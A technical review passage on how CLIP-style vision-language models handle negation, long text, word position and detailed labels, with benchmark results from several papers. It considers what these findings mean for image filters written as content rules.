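Most of the edits so far are meant to preserve a query's meaning, but adding "not" reverses it, and CLIP's scores often change too little to reflect that. Of these edits, negation matters most for content rules, because people naturally write them as prohibitions, such as "no nudity", or define the harmless class as "not a weapon".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark that tests how well vision-language models handle negation. It has about 79,000 examples across 18 task variations, covering photographs, video and chest X-rays. For each image, the researchers identified things that were present and things that were plausible but absent, such as a fork missing from a kitchen scene. They wrote captions from templates and used a language model to make many of them sound more natural.

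In a search task, the researchers added a statement such as "There is no fork in the image" to ordinary captions and measured how often the right image appeared among the first five results. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it appeared for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop is modest because the rest of the caption still describes the image. On pairs of generated images that differ by a single object, the score of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to sentence structure, fell by 23 points.

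The other task gives the model four captions for each image, one of them correct. Guessing would score 25%, and no model in the main comparison reached 40%. Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question. On VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption said what was in the picture, but 3% of the time when the right caption said what was not in the picture.

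A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, which indicates a consistent mistake. For example, a photograph of a dog might be paired with the captions "This image does not include a dog" and "This image does not include a cat". Only the second is true, but if "not" has little effect on the embedding, the first is the better match because it mentions a dog. A model that is better at matching nouns with pictures will therefore get such questions wrong more reliably. Larger models did no better, and neither did the newer SigLIP.

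The same error appears in classification with two labels. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked CLIP to sort photographs of faces by 40 attributes, using pairs of queries in the "a photo of a ..." style. One query named the attribute, such as wearing glasses, and the other put "not" before it. Its accuracy, with both classes counted equally, averaged 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%. With the same style of query, the model chose correctly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes 73.4% of the time. Classifying images as "a weapon" or "not a weapon" gives CLIP the same kind of problem as the face attributes.

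Park and colleagues traced much of CLIP's difficulty with negation to its training data. People seldom mention what is missing when they caption photographs, and only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M contain a negation. Many of those negations have nothing to do with what the picture leaves out. For example, the caption for a picture of ribs includes "You will NOT fail with this technique".

CLIP's text encoder keeps some information about the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was about 31% as long as a full embedding and pointed in a similar direction across concepts. Used alone, it ranked images without the concept above images with it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the four wordings tested, "not a" gave the strongest signal, followed by "without a", "lacking a" and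 finally "no", the usual word in a prohibition.

### Attempts to repair negation

Alhamoud and colleagues added negated captions to a set of about 10 million images and trained CLIP further on the result. On negated searches, the share of queries with the right image in the first five results rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But training on the same images with only their original captions raised it to 54.5%, so the negated captions account for only about a third of the gain. They made a clearer difference in the multiple-choice task, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when the training also included multiple-choice questions. The version trained with those questions was slightly worse than the original CLIP at ordinary searches.

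Training for negation often carries over badly to new tests. In *Not Just What's There*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared CoN-CLIP, a retrained model, with CLIPGlasses, their own add-on that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% on its own kind of test but 25.7%, about chance, on NegBench's COCO questions. CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% and 34.5% on the same two tests. The researchers also found that CoN-CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet had fallen from 53.9% to 51.0%. Park and colleagues instead found a small gain, from 62.0% to 63.1%, so the effect on ordinary classification is unsettled.

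Search benchmarks can also make a repair look better than it is. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a model that answers questions about images to check whether each result showed the right scene and whether it left out the excluded thing. CLIP's first result passed the first check for 47.2% of queries and both checks for 40.3%, compared with 62.0% and 53.1% for NegCLIP. But these figures imply that, with either model, about 85% of the first results that showed the right scene also left out the excluded thing, so NegCLIP's improvement came almost entirely from finding the right scene more often.

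The same researchers trained a simple classifier on the text encoder's internal states to tell captions from their negated versions, and it was at least 99% accurate. This shows that the internal states reflect negation, though the classifier could be detecting words like "no" and not what they apply to. Shifting the internal states in the direction the classifier found raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3% on 900 short queries. The model that Alhamoud and colleagues trained on negated captions reached 53.1%.

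Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that no single text embedding can properly handle a query that excludes something, such as "a cat without a dog". In their simplified model, the embedding space has one direction for each concept. An image with a dog has a positive amount α in the dog direction, an image without one has zero, and the query has some amount β. If two cat pictures differ only in whether a dog is present, the dog adds α × β to the score, so the picture with the dog ranks lower only if β is negative.

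Training gives little reason for β to become negative. The images that match the query contain no dogs, so β does not directly affect their scores. Because the embedding has a fixed length, setting β to zero and strengthening the cat direction raises those scores the most. Dogs then have no effect on a picture's score, and the two pictures tie.

The argument covers only the part of training that pulls matching pairs together. The part that pushes mismatched pairs apart could in principle teach a model to reject dogs, but Kim and colleagues expect it to produce a general response to "without" instead. The 70% result from *Similarity Is Not Logic* suggests that real embeddings can do slightly better than a tie.

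Their own method scores the excluded thing separately. A program finds the negated noun in the query, removes its direction from the query's embedding, and then subtracts a penalty if the image resembles the noun. They tested it on NegBench and on a new benchmark in which every search includes pictures that contain the excluded thing. These are the results for one version of CLIP:

| Method | Multiple choice, COCO (%) | New search benchmark (mean average precision, %) |
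|---|---|---|
| unmodified CLIP | 24.4 | 63.2 |
| NegCLIP | 28.5 | 64.4 |
| further training by Park and colleagues | 35.9 | 72.9 |
| further training by Alhamoud and colleagues | 54.4 | 68.8 |
| removing the noun's direction only | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| removing it and adding the penalty | 79.5 | 82.8 |

(Mean average precision is higher when the correct images come earlier in the list. Kim and colleagues give unmodified CLIP 24.4% on the multiple-choice questions and Alhamoud and colleagues give it 39.2%, so gains from the two papers aren't directly comparable.)

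The penalty also helped on eight other models, including three versions of SigLIP 2. Without correction, the largest of the three scored 23.9% on the multiple-choice questions, so newer training had not solved the problem. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) rewrites negated queries as affirmative ones. In video search, doing this and merging several rankings raised the share of searches with a correct first result from 24.7% to 30.4%.

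To enforce a rule such as "no nudity", a designer can score images against a description of nudity and have the program block those that score high. This keeps the negation out of the query, but the scores can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an image can score high for something it doesn't contain, and that their penalty therefore still produces false positives.

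## Why CLIP makes poor use of long text

Content rules often run to several sentences, with definitions, examples and exceptions. A designer who uses such a rule as a CLIP query loses part of it, because the text encoder processes only a fixed length of text. The encoder also makes poor use of much of the text that fits.

### The 77-token limit

The text encoder's limit of 77 tokens includes a start marker and an end marker, which leaves at most 75 tokens for the query. Radford and colleagues give the maximum as 76, but OpenAI's published code defaults to 77. Seventy-five tokens is about 60 words of ordinary description, or three to four sentences.

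By default, CLIP's published code stops with an error when a text is too long. If the user switches on truncation, the code keeps only the first 75 tokens of the text and adds the end marker. Two rules with the same first 75 tokens then get identical embeddings, even if one goes on to list exceptions.

Many newer models have the same limit or a lower one. *Clipstral* (2026), which presents a new model for images, video and text, lists its competitors' limits as 77 tokens for MetaCLIP 2, 64 for SigLIP 2 and 32 for PE-Core-L. It reports that these limits cut long captions severely and lowered the models' scores on four collections with such captions. But the limit can't be the only problem, because PE-Core-L ranked the right match first 54.8% of the time on average, while a version of MetaCLIP 2 with the 77-token limit and almost three times as many parameters did so 51.2% of the time.

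### A learned vector for every place

A Transformer processes text through attention, which lets each token use information from other tokens. Attention by itself doesn't account for a token's position in the text, so CLIP has a vector for each of the 77 positions and adds it to the embedding of the token there. For the word "dog" in the third position, the network's input is the sum of the vector for "dog" and the vector for position three. Training adjusts the position vectors along with the rest of the model.

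A caption trains a position vector only if it is long enough to reach that position. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, and the caption's embedding comes from the end marker. The empty positions after that marker therefore have no effect on any score. A caption that fills 14 positions trains the first 14 position vectors and leaves the other 63 unchanged.

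Few captions reach the later token positions. Radford and colleagues mention that many texts in CLIP's training data are a single sentence. OpenAI hasn't released that data, but standard caption collections give an idea of how long such sentences are. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, found an average of 13.5 tokens in the captions of COCO and 15.8 in those of Flickr30k, another collection of everyday photographs. A classification query such as "A photo of a boxer." takes up about eight positions, including its start and end markers, so it uses the position vectors that training adjusted most.

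### Slow gains beyond 20 tokens

In *Long-CLIP* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much text CLIP can use. They chose 200 photographs of busy city streets, similar enough that only the details distinguish them. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote a caption of about 100 words for each, and the researchers checked and corrected the captions. They then gave CLIP more and more of each caption and measured how often it ranked the right match first. Its performance improved only slowly once the text passed 20 tokens, or about 16 words. They concluded that CLIP's effective text length is no more than 20 tokens, about a quarter of the official limit.

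This experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Captions usually begin with the most important things in the picture, so the first 20 tokens may contain most of the useful information. To separate the two effects, a test has to move the same words to a different position.

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, tested the effect of position on Urban1k, a larger version of the street collection with 1,000 images. They cut each caption into six segments, kept one, replaced the others with blank padding and moved the remaining segment through all six positions. Whichever segment they kept, the search worked best when that segment came first. Filling the gaps with dummy Latin text instead of padding gave the same pattern. The caption's original first segment did better than the others when placed in the same position, so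 content mattered too.

Most of these results come from a model adapted to long text. Wu and Albreiki also found the preference for early positions in OpenAI's CLIP and in SigLIP, though it was weaker when they tested CLIP on COCO's short captions.

### "This is a photo." in front of a caption

Lavoie and colleagues tested four models of the same size: OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They used DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed human-written captions, and kept only the first two sentences of each caption. These average 46.6 tokens, well below the models' input limits, so the models could process all of the text.

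The researchers then put between one and five copies of "This is a photo." in front of the text. The sentence is true of every image in the collection, so it adds nothing that helps the search, but it moves the useful words later in the text. Search results got worse for all four models, and much more so for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even with only one or two copies. Five copies add roughly 20 to 25 tokens, which may have pushed some captions past the 64-token limit of the SigLIP models, but one or two copies add too few for that to be the main cause.

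In another test, Lavoie and colleagues swapped the two sentences. The first sentence of a DOCCI caption usually summarises the scene and the second adds details, so the swap moved the summary later without removing any text. All four models did worse on DOCCI, and SigLIP 2 lost the most, 8.5 percentage points. For the SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. SigLIP 2 is the newest of the four and did best on captions in their normal order, so progress on ordinary benchmarks hasn't removed the sensitivity to position.

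The effect was weaker on Urban1k, where swapping the sentences hardly changed the results of OpenAI's CLIP. It gained 0.1 points when searching for images and lost 1.3 when searching for captions. Lavoie and colleagues suggest this may be because the model performs poorly on Urban1k in general. Removing the second sentence lowered CLIP's accuracy at finding the right caption by 21.5 points on Urban1k, compared with 9.5 on DOCCI, probably because many Urban1k captions have similar summaries.

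### Long-CLIP and the first 20 places

A straightforward way to let CLIP read longer texts is to stretch its position vectors over more places. A program spreads the 77 existing vectors out, fills the gaps by blending neighbouring vectors, and then trains the model further on long captions. Zhang and colleagues tried this by stretching every place by a factor of three. According to their paper, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 13.1 points. (The accuracies it lists, 68.4% before and 55.1% after, differ by 13.3.)

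They give two reasons for the loss. First, stretching by a factor of three gives position 15 the vector that used to mark position 5. This disturbs the early positions, which CLIP had learned well and which short queries depend on. Second, training only on long captions pushes the image encoder to represent every detail of a picture, important or not, so the image embeddings match short labels less well.

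Their own model, Long-CLIP, keeps the first 20 position vectors unchanged and stretches only the other 57, by a factor of four. This gives 20 + 57 × 4 = 248 places. If *P*(*k*) is the old vector for place *k*, the new vector for a place beyond 20 is

$$P'(k) = (1-\alpha)\,P(\lfloor q \rfloor) + \alpha\,P(\lceil q \rceil), \qquad q = 20 + \frac{k-20}{4}, \qquad \alpha = q - \lfloor q \rfloor$$

Here ⌊*q*⌋ and ⌈*q*⌉ are *q* rounded down and up. For example, new place 22 has *q* = 20.5, so its vector lies halfway between the old vectors for places 20 and 21. (The formula as printed in the paper divides the whole of *k* by four, which would build the vector for place 21 from those for places 5 and 6. The version here follows the paper's description of the method.)

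Long-CLIP's training also matches each image with two texts. One is the full caption. The other is a short summary of it, which the training program compares with a simplified image embedding that keeps only the 32 main components. The summary is meant to teach the model which parts of a scene matter most. Zhang and colleagues trained on about a million images with long captions and tested each change separately:

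| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Right image ranked first, 200 street scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 68.4 | 46.0 |
| all places stretched | 55.1 | 78.0 |
| all places stretched, with summaries | 58.8 | 76.5 |
| first 20 places kept | 65.6 | 78.0 |
| first 20 places kept, with summaries (Long-CLIP) | 66.8 | 79.0 |

Keeping the first 20 vectors recovered 10.5 of the 13.3 points lost. It made no difference to search with long captions in the two versions trained without summaries. The finished model was still 1.6 points below the original on ImageNet, but its average over five classification datasets was unchanged.

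Other researchers still stretch the vectors this way. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), for example, does so to extend CLIP's text encoder from 77 to 248 tokens.

### Moving or removing the summary sentence

Long-CLIP can read 248 tokens, but Lavoie and colleagues found that it still depends heavily on the first few. They searched DOCCI with the complete captions, then swapped the first and fourth sentences. The share of searches that ranked the right image first fell by 9.7 points. Deleting the first sentence, which is a summary, lowered the share by 17.1 points, but some of that drop comes from the lost information. The swap keeps every sentence, so it is the cleaner test of position.

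One proposed explanation is the way people and language models write long captions. Nearly all such captions open with a one-sentence summary, and a model that has already learned from short captions can match most images by that sentence alone, so training on long captions does little to make it use the rest. In Long-CLIP, the scores of matching images and texts on DOCCI averaged 0.320 with the summary alone and 0.308 with the full caption, so adding correct description lowered the score slightly.

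Attention values inside Long-CLIP also suggest that the model favours both early words and summaries. Its end marker attends most strongly to the early tokens, and this attention declines steadily after about the tenth token. When Lavoie and colleagues moved the summary to fourth position, the early positions still received more attention than the later ones, but the summary received more than its new position normally would.

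Wu and Albreiki trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order, so that the summary no longer came first. Moving the first segment of a caption to the end then reduced this version's share of correct first results from 58.1% to 38.2%, compared with a drop from 58.1% to 27.8% for the normal version. The order of sentences in the training captions therefore explains some, but not all, of the preference for early words.

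Replacing the learned position vectors doesn't solve the problem either. TULIP, also built for long captions, encodes the distances between tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. When Wu and Albreiki moved the first segment back by two positions, TULIP's share of correct first results fell from 66% to 6.5%, while Long-CLIP's fell from 58.2% to 48.5%. Lavoie and colleagues also tried averaging the text encoder's output over all tokens instead of reading it at the end marker. Long-CLIP still lost 11.0 points when they swapped the sentences, compared with 10.4 in its usual form.

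### DeBias-CLIP

Lavoie and colleagues' remedy, DeBias-CLIP, keeps Long-CLIP's architecture and changes the training text. The model still learns from each full caption. But instead of the summary, its second text is one that a program makes from the caption in three steps:

1. It deletes the opening summary sentence.
2. It picks a random number of the remaining sentences, in random order.
3. It inserts a random amount of blank padding after the start marker, so that the text begins at a later place.

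Deleting the summary makes the model match the image by its details, and the padding gives the later position vectors more training. The researchers added these changes to Long-CLIP one at a time and measured how often the correct image ranked first for a caption. They tested on Urban1k and DOCCI, which have long captions, and on COCO and Flickr30k, which have short ones.

| Model | Urban1k (%) | DOCCI (%) | COCO (%) | Flickr30k (%) |
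|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 53.4 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| Long-CLIP | 79.5 | 71.4 | 40.4 | 34.1 |
| Long-CLIP, trained three times as long | 82.7 | 75.2 | 40.6 | 33.9 |
| summary deleted | 92.6 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 35.7 |
| sentences also picked at random | 92.5 | 80.8 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| padding also added (DeBias-CLIP) | 93.0 | 79.7 | 43.0 | 36.6 |

Deleting the summary produced nearly all of the improvement on long captions. Random selection by itself changed little. Padding raised the score by about one point on the short captions and lowered it by about one on DOCCI.

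DeBias-CLIP is less sensitive to sentence order than Long-CLIP, but it still favors early text. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its score on DOCCI by 3.5 points, compared with 9.7 for Long-CLIP. With the same training, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after the swap. Deleting the summary from the search text lowered the score of a larger version of DeBias-CLIP by 12.1 points and that of the equivalent Long-CLIP by 18.3. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, a plain-language account from Mila, the Canadian institute where several of the DeBias-CLIP researchers work, describes the model as "consistently accurate" in these tests, which is too generous for a loss of 12 points.

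### From image search to a long rule

These experiments on word position all measure search, which means matching a detailed caption to its own image among hundreds or thousands of others. Classification uses the same text embedding, so a detail that barely affects the embedding can't do much to separate two labels either. But the experiments don't show how many classification errors this causes, and class names usually fall within the first ten positions, where the position vectors are well trained. None of these researchers moved words around inside labels and measured accuracy. Wu and Albreiki ran a test on ImageNet, but they moved parts of the image, not the text.

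Changes that improve CLIP's search with long text can make its classification worse. In Long-CLIP's experiments, simple stretching improved search by 32 points but made classification much worse. *ERCLIP* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a milder method, which trains CLIP on 20,000 images with long captions. The method encodes each sentence separately and averages the results, so that no sentence is cut off during training. The share of long captions for which the search returned the right image rose from 55.9% to 67.6%, averaged over four collections, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 62.3%. Adding a training objective that kept the embeddings close to the originals recovered 1.8 of the 6.1 points lost. Lavoie and colleagues tested DeBias-CLIP on search and image generation but not on classification, so its effect on short labels is unknown.

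The search results still suggest that words after the opening of a long filter rule count for less. Suppose a marketplace uses this text as its query: "This policy applies to all images that users upload to the marketplace. Sellers may not post pictures of handguns." The first sentence describes nothing visible, and it pushes "handguns" back to about the twentieth place, much as "This is a photo." pushed back the useful words in the DOCCI captions. It also puts words such as "marketplace" in the positions that most affect the encoder's output, which could raise the scores of pictures of market stalls. The query "a photo of a handgun" avoids both problems.

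Exceptions usually come at the end of a rule, where they have the least influence. If the marketplace added "Toy guns and museum pieces are allowed", the sentence might hardly change the embedding. Any change would probably raise the scores of the toy guns it was supposed to protect, much as a query with "not" often favours the thing it excludes. If the exception came after the first 75 tokens, a program that truncates text would drop it entirely.

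## When extra words help and when they hurt

The search experiments leave open what a longer label does to classification. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, tested this directly on a small scale. They took 285 COCO photographs of people who were sitting, standing, or walking or running, with about 95 of each, and wrote labels for the three postures at three levels of detail:

- The simplest labels followed the pattern "a photo of a person [class]".
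- The next level described an action, as in "a person seated on a chair" or "a person mid-stride with one foot off the ground".
- The most detailed labels gave the position of the body, such as "hips and knees bent at right angles" for sitting.

| Labels | MetaCLIP 2 accuracy (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) | SigLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| class name | 68.8 | 71.2 | 36.5 |
| action | 55.1 | 52.6 | 31.6 |
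| body position | 56.5 | 62.8 | 31.2 |

(MetaCLIP 2 is a newer model of CLIP's design. The paper gives the second model's name as OpenCLIP, but the file it lists is OpenAI's own CLIP.)

All three models were most accurate with the plainest labels. MetaCLIP 2's accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points, or 39 images, from the first level of labels to the second. When the test covered only sitting and walking/running, its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 75.1%. Heat maps showed that the detailed labels made the scores depend more on the hips, legs and torso and less on the background, which is desirable, but accuracy still fell.

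Tang and Jacob conclude that a weaker model can benefit from detail, but their evidence is thin. In the two-posture test, SigLIP's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for walking or running rose from 0.364 with plain labels to 0.566 with descriptions of body positions. But its correct answers fell from 109 to 104 out of 193, so it lost more on the other posture than it gained on this one. In the three-posture test, SigLIP scored about the same as always answering "walking or running" would have, which is 34.4%. Models of this family usually do much better, so the setup may have been faulty.

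With 285 images, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so random variation in which images were chosen can't explain the drop in MetaCLIP 2's score. The small number of phrases is a bigger weakness. Each level had one label per posture, so the experiment compares only nine phrases, and Tang and Jacob acknowledge that a paraphrase at the same level can shift the scores. Some phrases also exclude people who belong to the class. Someone sitting on the grass isn't "seated on a chair", and someone walking may have both feet on the ground. The most detailed labels also omit the name of the posture, which mixes the effect of adding detail with that of removing the name.

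### Adding true details one at a time

In *VL-Taboo*, Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022) lengthened labels more gradually and used much larger collections, one with 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and the other with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They started with "a photo of a" and the class name, then added attributes one by one, as in "a photo of a woodpecker that has head pattern crested". They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and FLAVA, which was also trained on several tasks other than matching images with texts.

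In one test, only the correct label received attributes, all of them true of the image. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell slightly and FLAVA's fell a lot, although the added words should have made the task easier. CLIP's accuracy rose with the first few attributes, then tended to drop below its starting point.

The researchers then attached the same attributes to every label, so the labels were equally long and differed only in the class name. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level on all three models, and FLAVA's large drop disappeared. The loss of accuracy in the first test therefore came mostly from comparing a long label with short ones. Labels in a list should be similar in length and form, because a much longer label can score lower than the others even when every word of it is true.

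A third version gave each label the true attributes of its own class, as a careful user would. CLIP improved slightly on both collections, and OpenCLIP improved only on the animals. Vogel and colleagues also had the models choose between a label with the right name but all the wrong attributes and a label with a wrong name but all the right attributes. All three models chose the right name more often, though FLAVA did so less often as the number of attributes grew.

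Class names probably matter more than added descriptions because the models learned the names directly. Vogel and colleagues counted how often ImageNet's class names occur in the captions of LAION-400M and found that most appear between 100 and 100,000 times. A model trained on thousands of captions containing the word "lion" doesn't need a query that also mentions the mane.

### Descriptions written by language models

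Writing descriptions by hand for a thousand classes is tedious, so in 2022 Menon and Vondrick used the language model GPT-3 to list the visible features of each class. They turned each feature into a query, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and scored each class by the average similarity between the image and that class's queries, much as with averaged templates. At about the same time, Pratt and colleagues used GPT-3 to write whole sentences about each class. Both methods seemed to explain the classifications as well as improve accuracy, since a user could read which features had scored high.

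Menon and Vondrick's descriptions raised CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets slightly, from 57.3% to 58.6%, in tests by Roth, Kim and colleagues (*Waffling around for Performance*, 2023). The gain was 2.5 points on satellite images and 0.2 on food. In a further test on car models, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, perhaps because GPT-3 gave similar descriptions to different cars from the same maker. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports a larger gain on ImageNet, from 55.3% to 59.5%, with a different version of CLIP. The baseline there was the class name alone, while Roth and colleagues used "A photo of a {class}.", which is usually a stronger query.

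Many of the descriptions are poor. Roth and colleagues point out that GPT-3 described the same food as both "steamed" and "fried", listed smells, and gave "webbed feet" as a feature of the dish Peking duck. If such descriptions raise accuracy, something other than their meaning may be responsible.

### Random words did as well

Roth and colleagues tested this by replacing the descriptions with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, produces queries such as "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud" and "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". It uses 30 such queries per class and averages their scores as before. The table gives average accuracy over the same eight datasets.

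| Queries | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}." | 57.34 |
| with GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56 |
| with one random set of those descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| with each class given another class's descriptions | 55.03 |
| with random words and characters | 58.57 |
| with a broad category, such as "food", and no description | 58.96 |
| with a broad category and random words | 59.47 |
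| with a broad category, random words and GPT-3's descriptions | 60.21 |

Random words gave almost the same accuracy as GPT-3's descriptions. On two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Both probably help because of averaging, as with the 80 templates on ImageNet. Using only the best-matching description for each class, instead of averaging over all of them, gave slightly lower accuracy than plain CLIP over eleven datasets. If CLIP were recognising the features in the descriptions, the best match should have been informative.

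The meaning of the descriptions still has some effect. Swapping the lists between classes lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to below plain CLIP, so descriptions of the wrong class do harm. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more of CLIP's answers than random words did, for better and for worse, and adding them to the best nonsense version raised accuracy by another 0.7 points. Correct descriptions seem to add little because the class name already conveys most of the same information.

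The broad category did better than the descriptions on average, although it applied to only five of the eight datasets. GPT-3 chose it from all the class names together. It helped most on satellite images, where "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. Labels there include "Industrial" and "Residential", which are hard to connect to a picture without knowing the subject. One or two words that clarify what a label refers to can therefore help more than a list of features.

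### Accuracy without the class name

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* tests queries that keep the descriptions but leave out the class names. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%, and the paper concludes that accuracy depends on the class names.

That is mostly right, but classifying images from descriptions alone is a hard test. Guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so a score of 15.5% means the descriptions do carry information. Many features belong to dozens of classes, and no list of five or ten can single out one breed of dog. The score shows that descriptions can't replace names, but not how much they add to a name. The comparison with random words is better evidence for that.

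According to the paper, the problem is that a language model describes a class in general, without seeing the pictures to be classified. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless drawing. Even so, adding descriptions to the class names raised overall accuracy on that collection from 31.6% to 33.8%. On another collection, of paintings, toys and other renditions, it lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%.

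The remedy is to score a large pool of attributes against labelled images of each class and keep the highest-scoring ones. When the queries left out class names, choosing five attributes per class from GPT-3's own pool raised accuracy to 19.4%, and choosing from a larger pool raised it to 23.8%. With 16 images per class and no limit on the number of attributes, accuracy reached 45.5%, still well below the accuracy of the class name alone. When the names were put back, the best selection scored 60.8%, only 1.3 points above GPT-3's descriptions.

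Much longer texts follow the same pattern. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) gave CLIP a document about each class. Adding the document to the class name raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.2% on animals, from 54.1% to 57.6% on birds and from 66.8% to 71.0% on flowers. Using the document without the name lowered accuracy to 47.2% on animals, 14.1% on birds and 18.2% on flowers.

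### Descriptions that separate similar classes

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) make the best case for descriptions in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*. They argue that the earlier methods used the wrong ones. "Sailing through the air" can help tell an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" can't because it fits both. Their program first finds the three class names that best match an image. It then uses labelled images to find descriptions that score high for one of the three and low for the other two.

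On the 200 bird species, plain CLIP scored 51.7%, random words 52.4% and descriptions selected in this way up to 56.6%. This gain is too large to come from averaging alone. On ImageNet, the best selection reached 63.5%, barely above the 63.3% for random words. Results on satellite images ranged from 44.5% to 58.6%, depending on the source and number of descriptions. Ma and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's cluttered backgrounds make it hard to find descriptions that hold for a whole class.

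With no weight on the class name, GPT-style descriptions, assigned by a language model, scored 11.7% on ImageNet, and the selected ones scored 50.1%. Part of that difference probably arises because the selected descriptions only had to separate a shortlist of three classes that CLIP had already picked by name. If the right class were on the shortlist for 80% of images, guessing among the three would score about 27%. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.08% in the same table, about what guessing among all 1,000 classes would give, so that test can't have used the shortlist.

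Descriptions therefore seem to help when the classes are similar, the words describe a difference between them, and labelled images confirm that CLIP responds to those words. Someone who writes a label without testing it on labelled images meets at most the first two conditions.

### Detailed text can score higher even when it is wrong

The amount of detail in a text also changes its similarity score. Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, compared several kinds of correct text for COCO photographs:

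- a label for one thing in the picture, such as "a photo of a dog"
- a label that lists everything annotated in the picture, such as "a photo of dog, person, ball"
- an ordinary COCO caption
- a much longer description of the scene

Ordinary captions scored highest. The lists scored lower and single labels lower still, although all of them were true. The long descriptions also scored below the captions.

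For each image, Xu and colleagues then mixed the correct texts with 100 wrong ones and used mean average precision to measure how well CLIP ranked the correct texts above the wrong ones. The wrong texts were captions of random images, captions of similar images, and the image's own captions with one noun changed to something not in the image.

| Correct text | Against captions of random images (%) | Against captions of similar images (%) | Against captions with one wrong noun (%) |
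|---|---|---|---|
| single label | 55.7 | 30.2 | 4.5 |
| list of labels | 74.4 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| COCO caption | 94.8 | 82.8 | 28.1 |
| long description | 81.3 | 60.0 | 13.6 |

With one correct text among 101, a random order would average about 5%, so CLIP almost completely failed to rank a true single label above captions that contain an error. If an image shows a dog but no cow, "A photo of a dog" can easily score below a fluent caption about a dog and a cow on a sofa. The largest OpenCLIP model tested scored 5.8% on the same comparison, so a bigger model and more training data hardly helped.

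*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) used a stricter test, adding a single wrong detail to a short correct text. For example, "a dog" might become "a dog on a skateboard" for a picture with no skateboard. The researchers checked the examples by hand. On 509 comparisons with COCO images, CLIP scored the correct short text higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest, at 27.8%, when the added detail was a relation between two things. On two other sets of comparisons, overall accuracy was 28.6% and 36.1%.

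Kargi and colleagues attribute this to training on whole captions, which rarely requires the model to judge whether each part of a caption is true. Their model, CS-CLIP, also trains on single phrases paired with slightly altered false versions. It scored the correct short text higher 76.4% of the time, but its average accuracy on ordinary zero-shot classification fell from 63.6% to 59.9%. That drop was about two points larger than the drop from further training on COCO alone.

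These results suggest that adding details to narrow a filter's query can broaden it instead. If the query becomes "a man holding a knife in a kitchen", pictures of men in kitchens may score higher than before, with or without a knife.

### A "sweet spot" in hotel rooms

Sultan, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Exploring CLIP for Real World, Text-based Image Retrieval*, tested how much detail is most useful in a search query. The question matters to sex trafficking investigators, who sometimes need to identify a hotel room from a photograph with the main part blocked out and might find it with a written description. The researchers described 46 rooms at four levels of detail and searched for each description in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of image-text pairs. The first level listed the objects, the second added colours, and the others added patterns, materials and positions. The average similarity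 between a description and its best-matching image was highest at the second level, which the researchers call a "sweet-spot", though the scores varied widely.

The study didn't measure whether the search found the right room, and a high score doesn't show that it did. The similarity scores in its published examples run from 0.045 to 0.742, far outside CLIP's usual range, and the four scores for each room add up to 1, as softmax shares do. If they were computed with CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100, the best and worst descriptions of a room differ by only 0.02 to 0.03 in actual similarity.

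The best-scoring query length also varied between series. In the two published examples, the highest-scoring descriptions had about 40 words. In another series, which began with "hotel room with hanging lamp sconce", the six-word opening scored highest and every addition lowered the score. For a car, scores generally rose from "a car" to "a red sports car with a sunroof". One room description at the highest level of detail has 77 words, more than CLIP can read, so the text encoder probably never received its last sentence.

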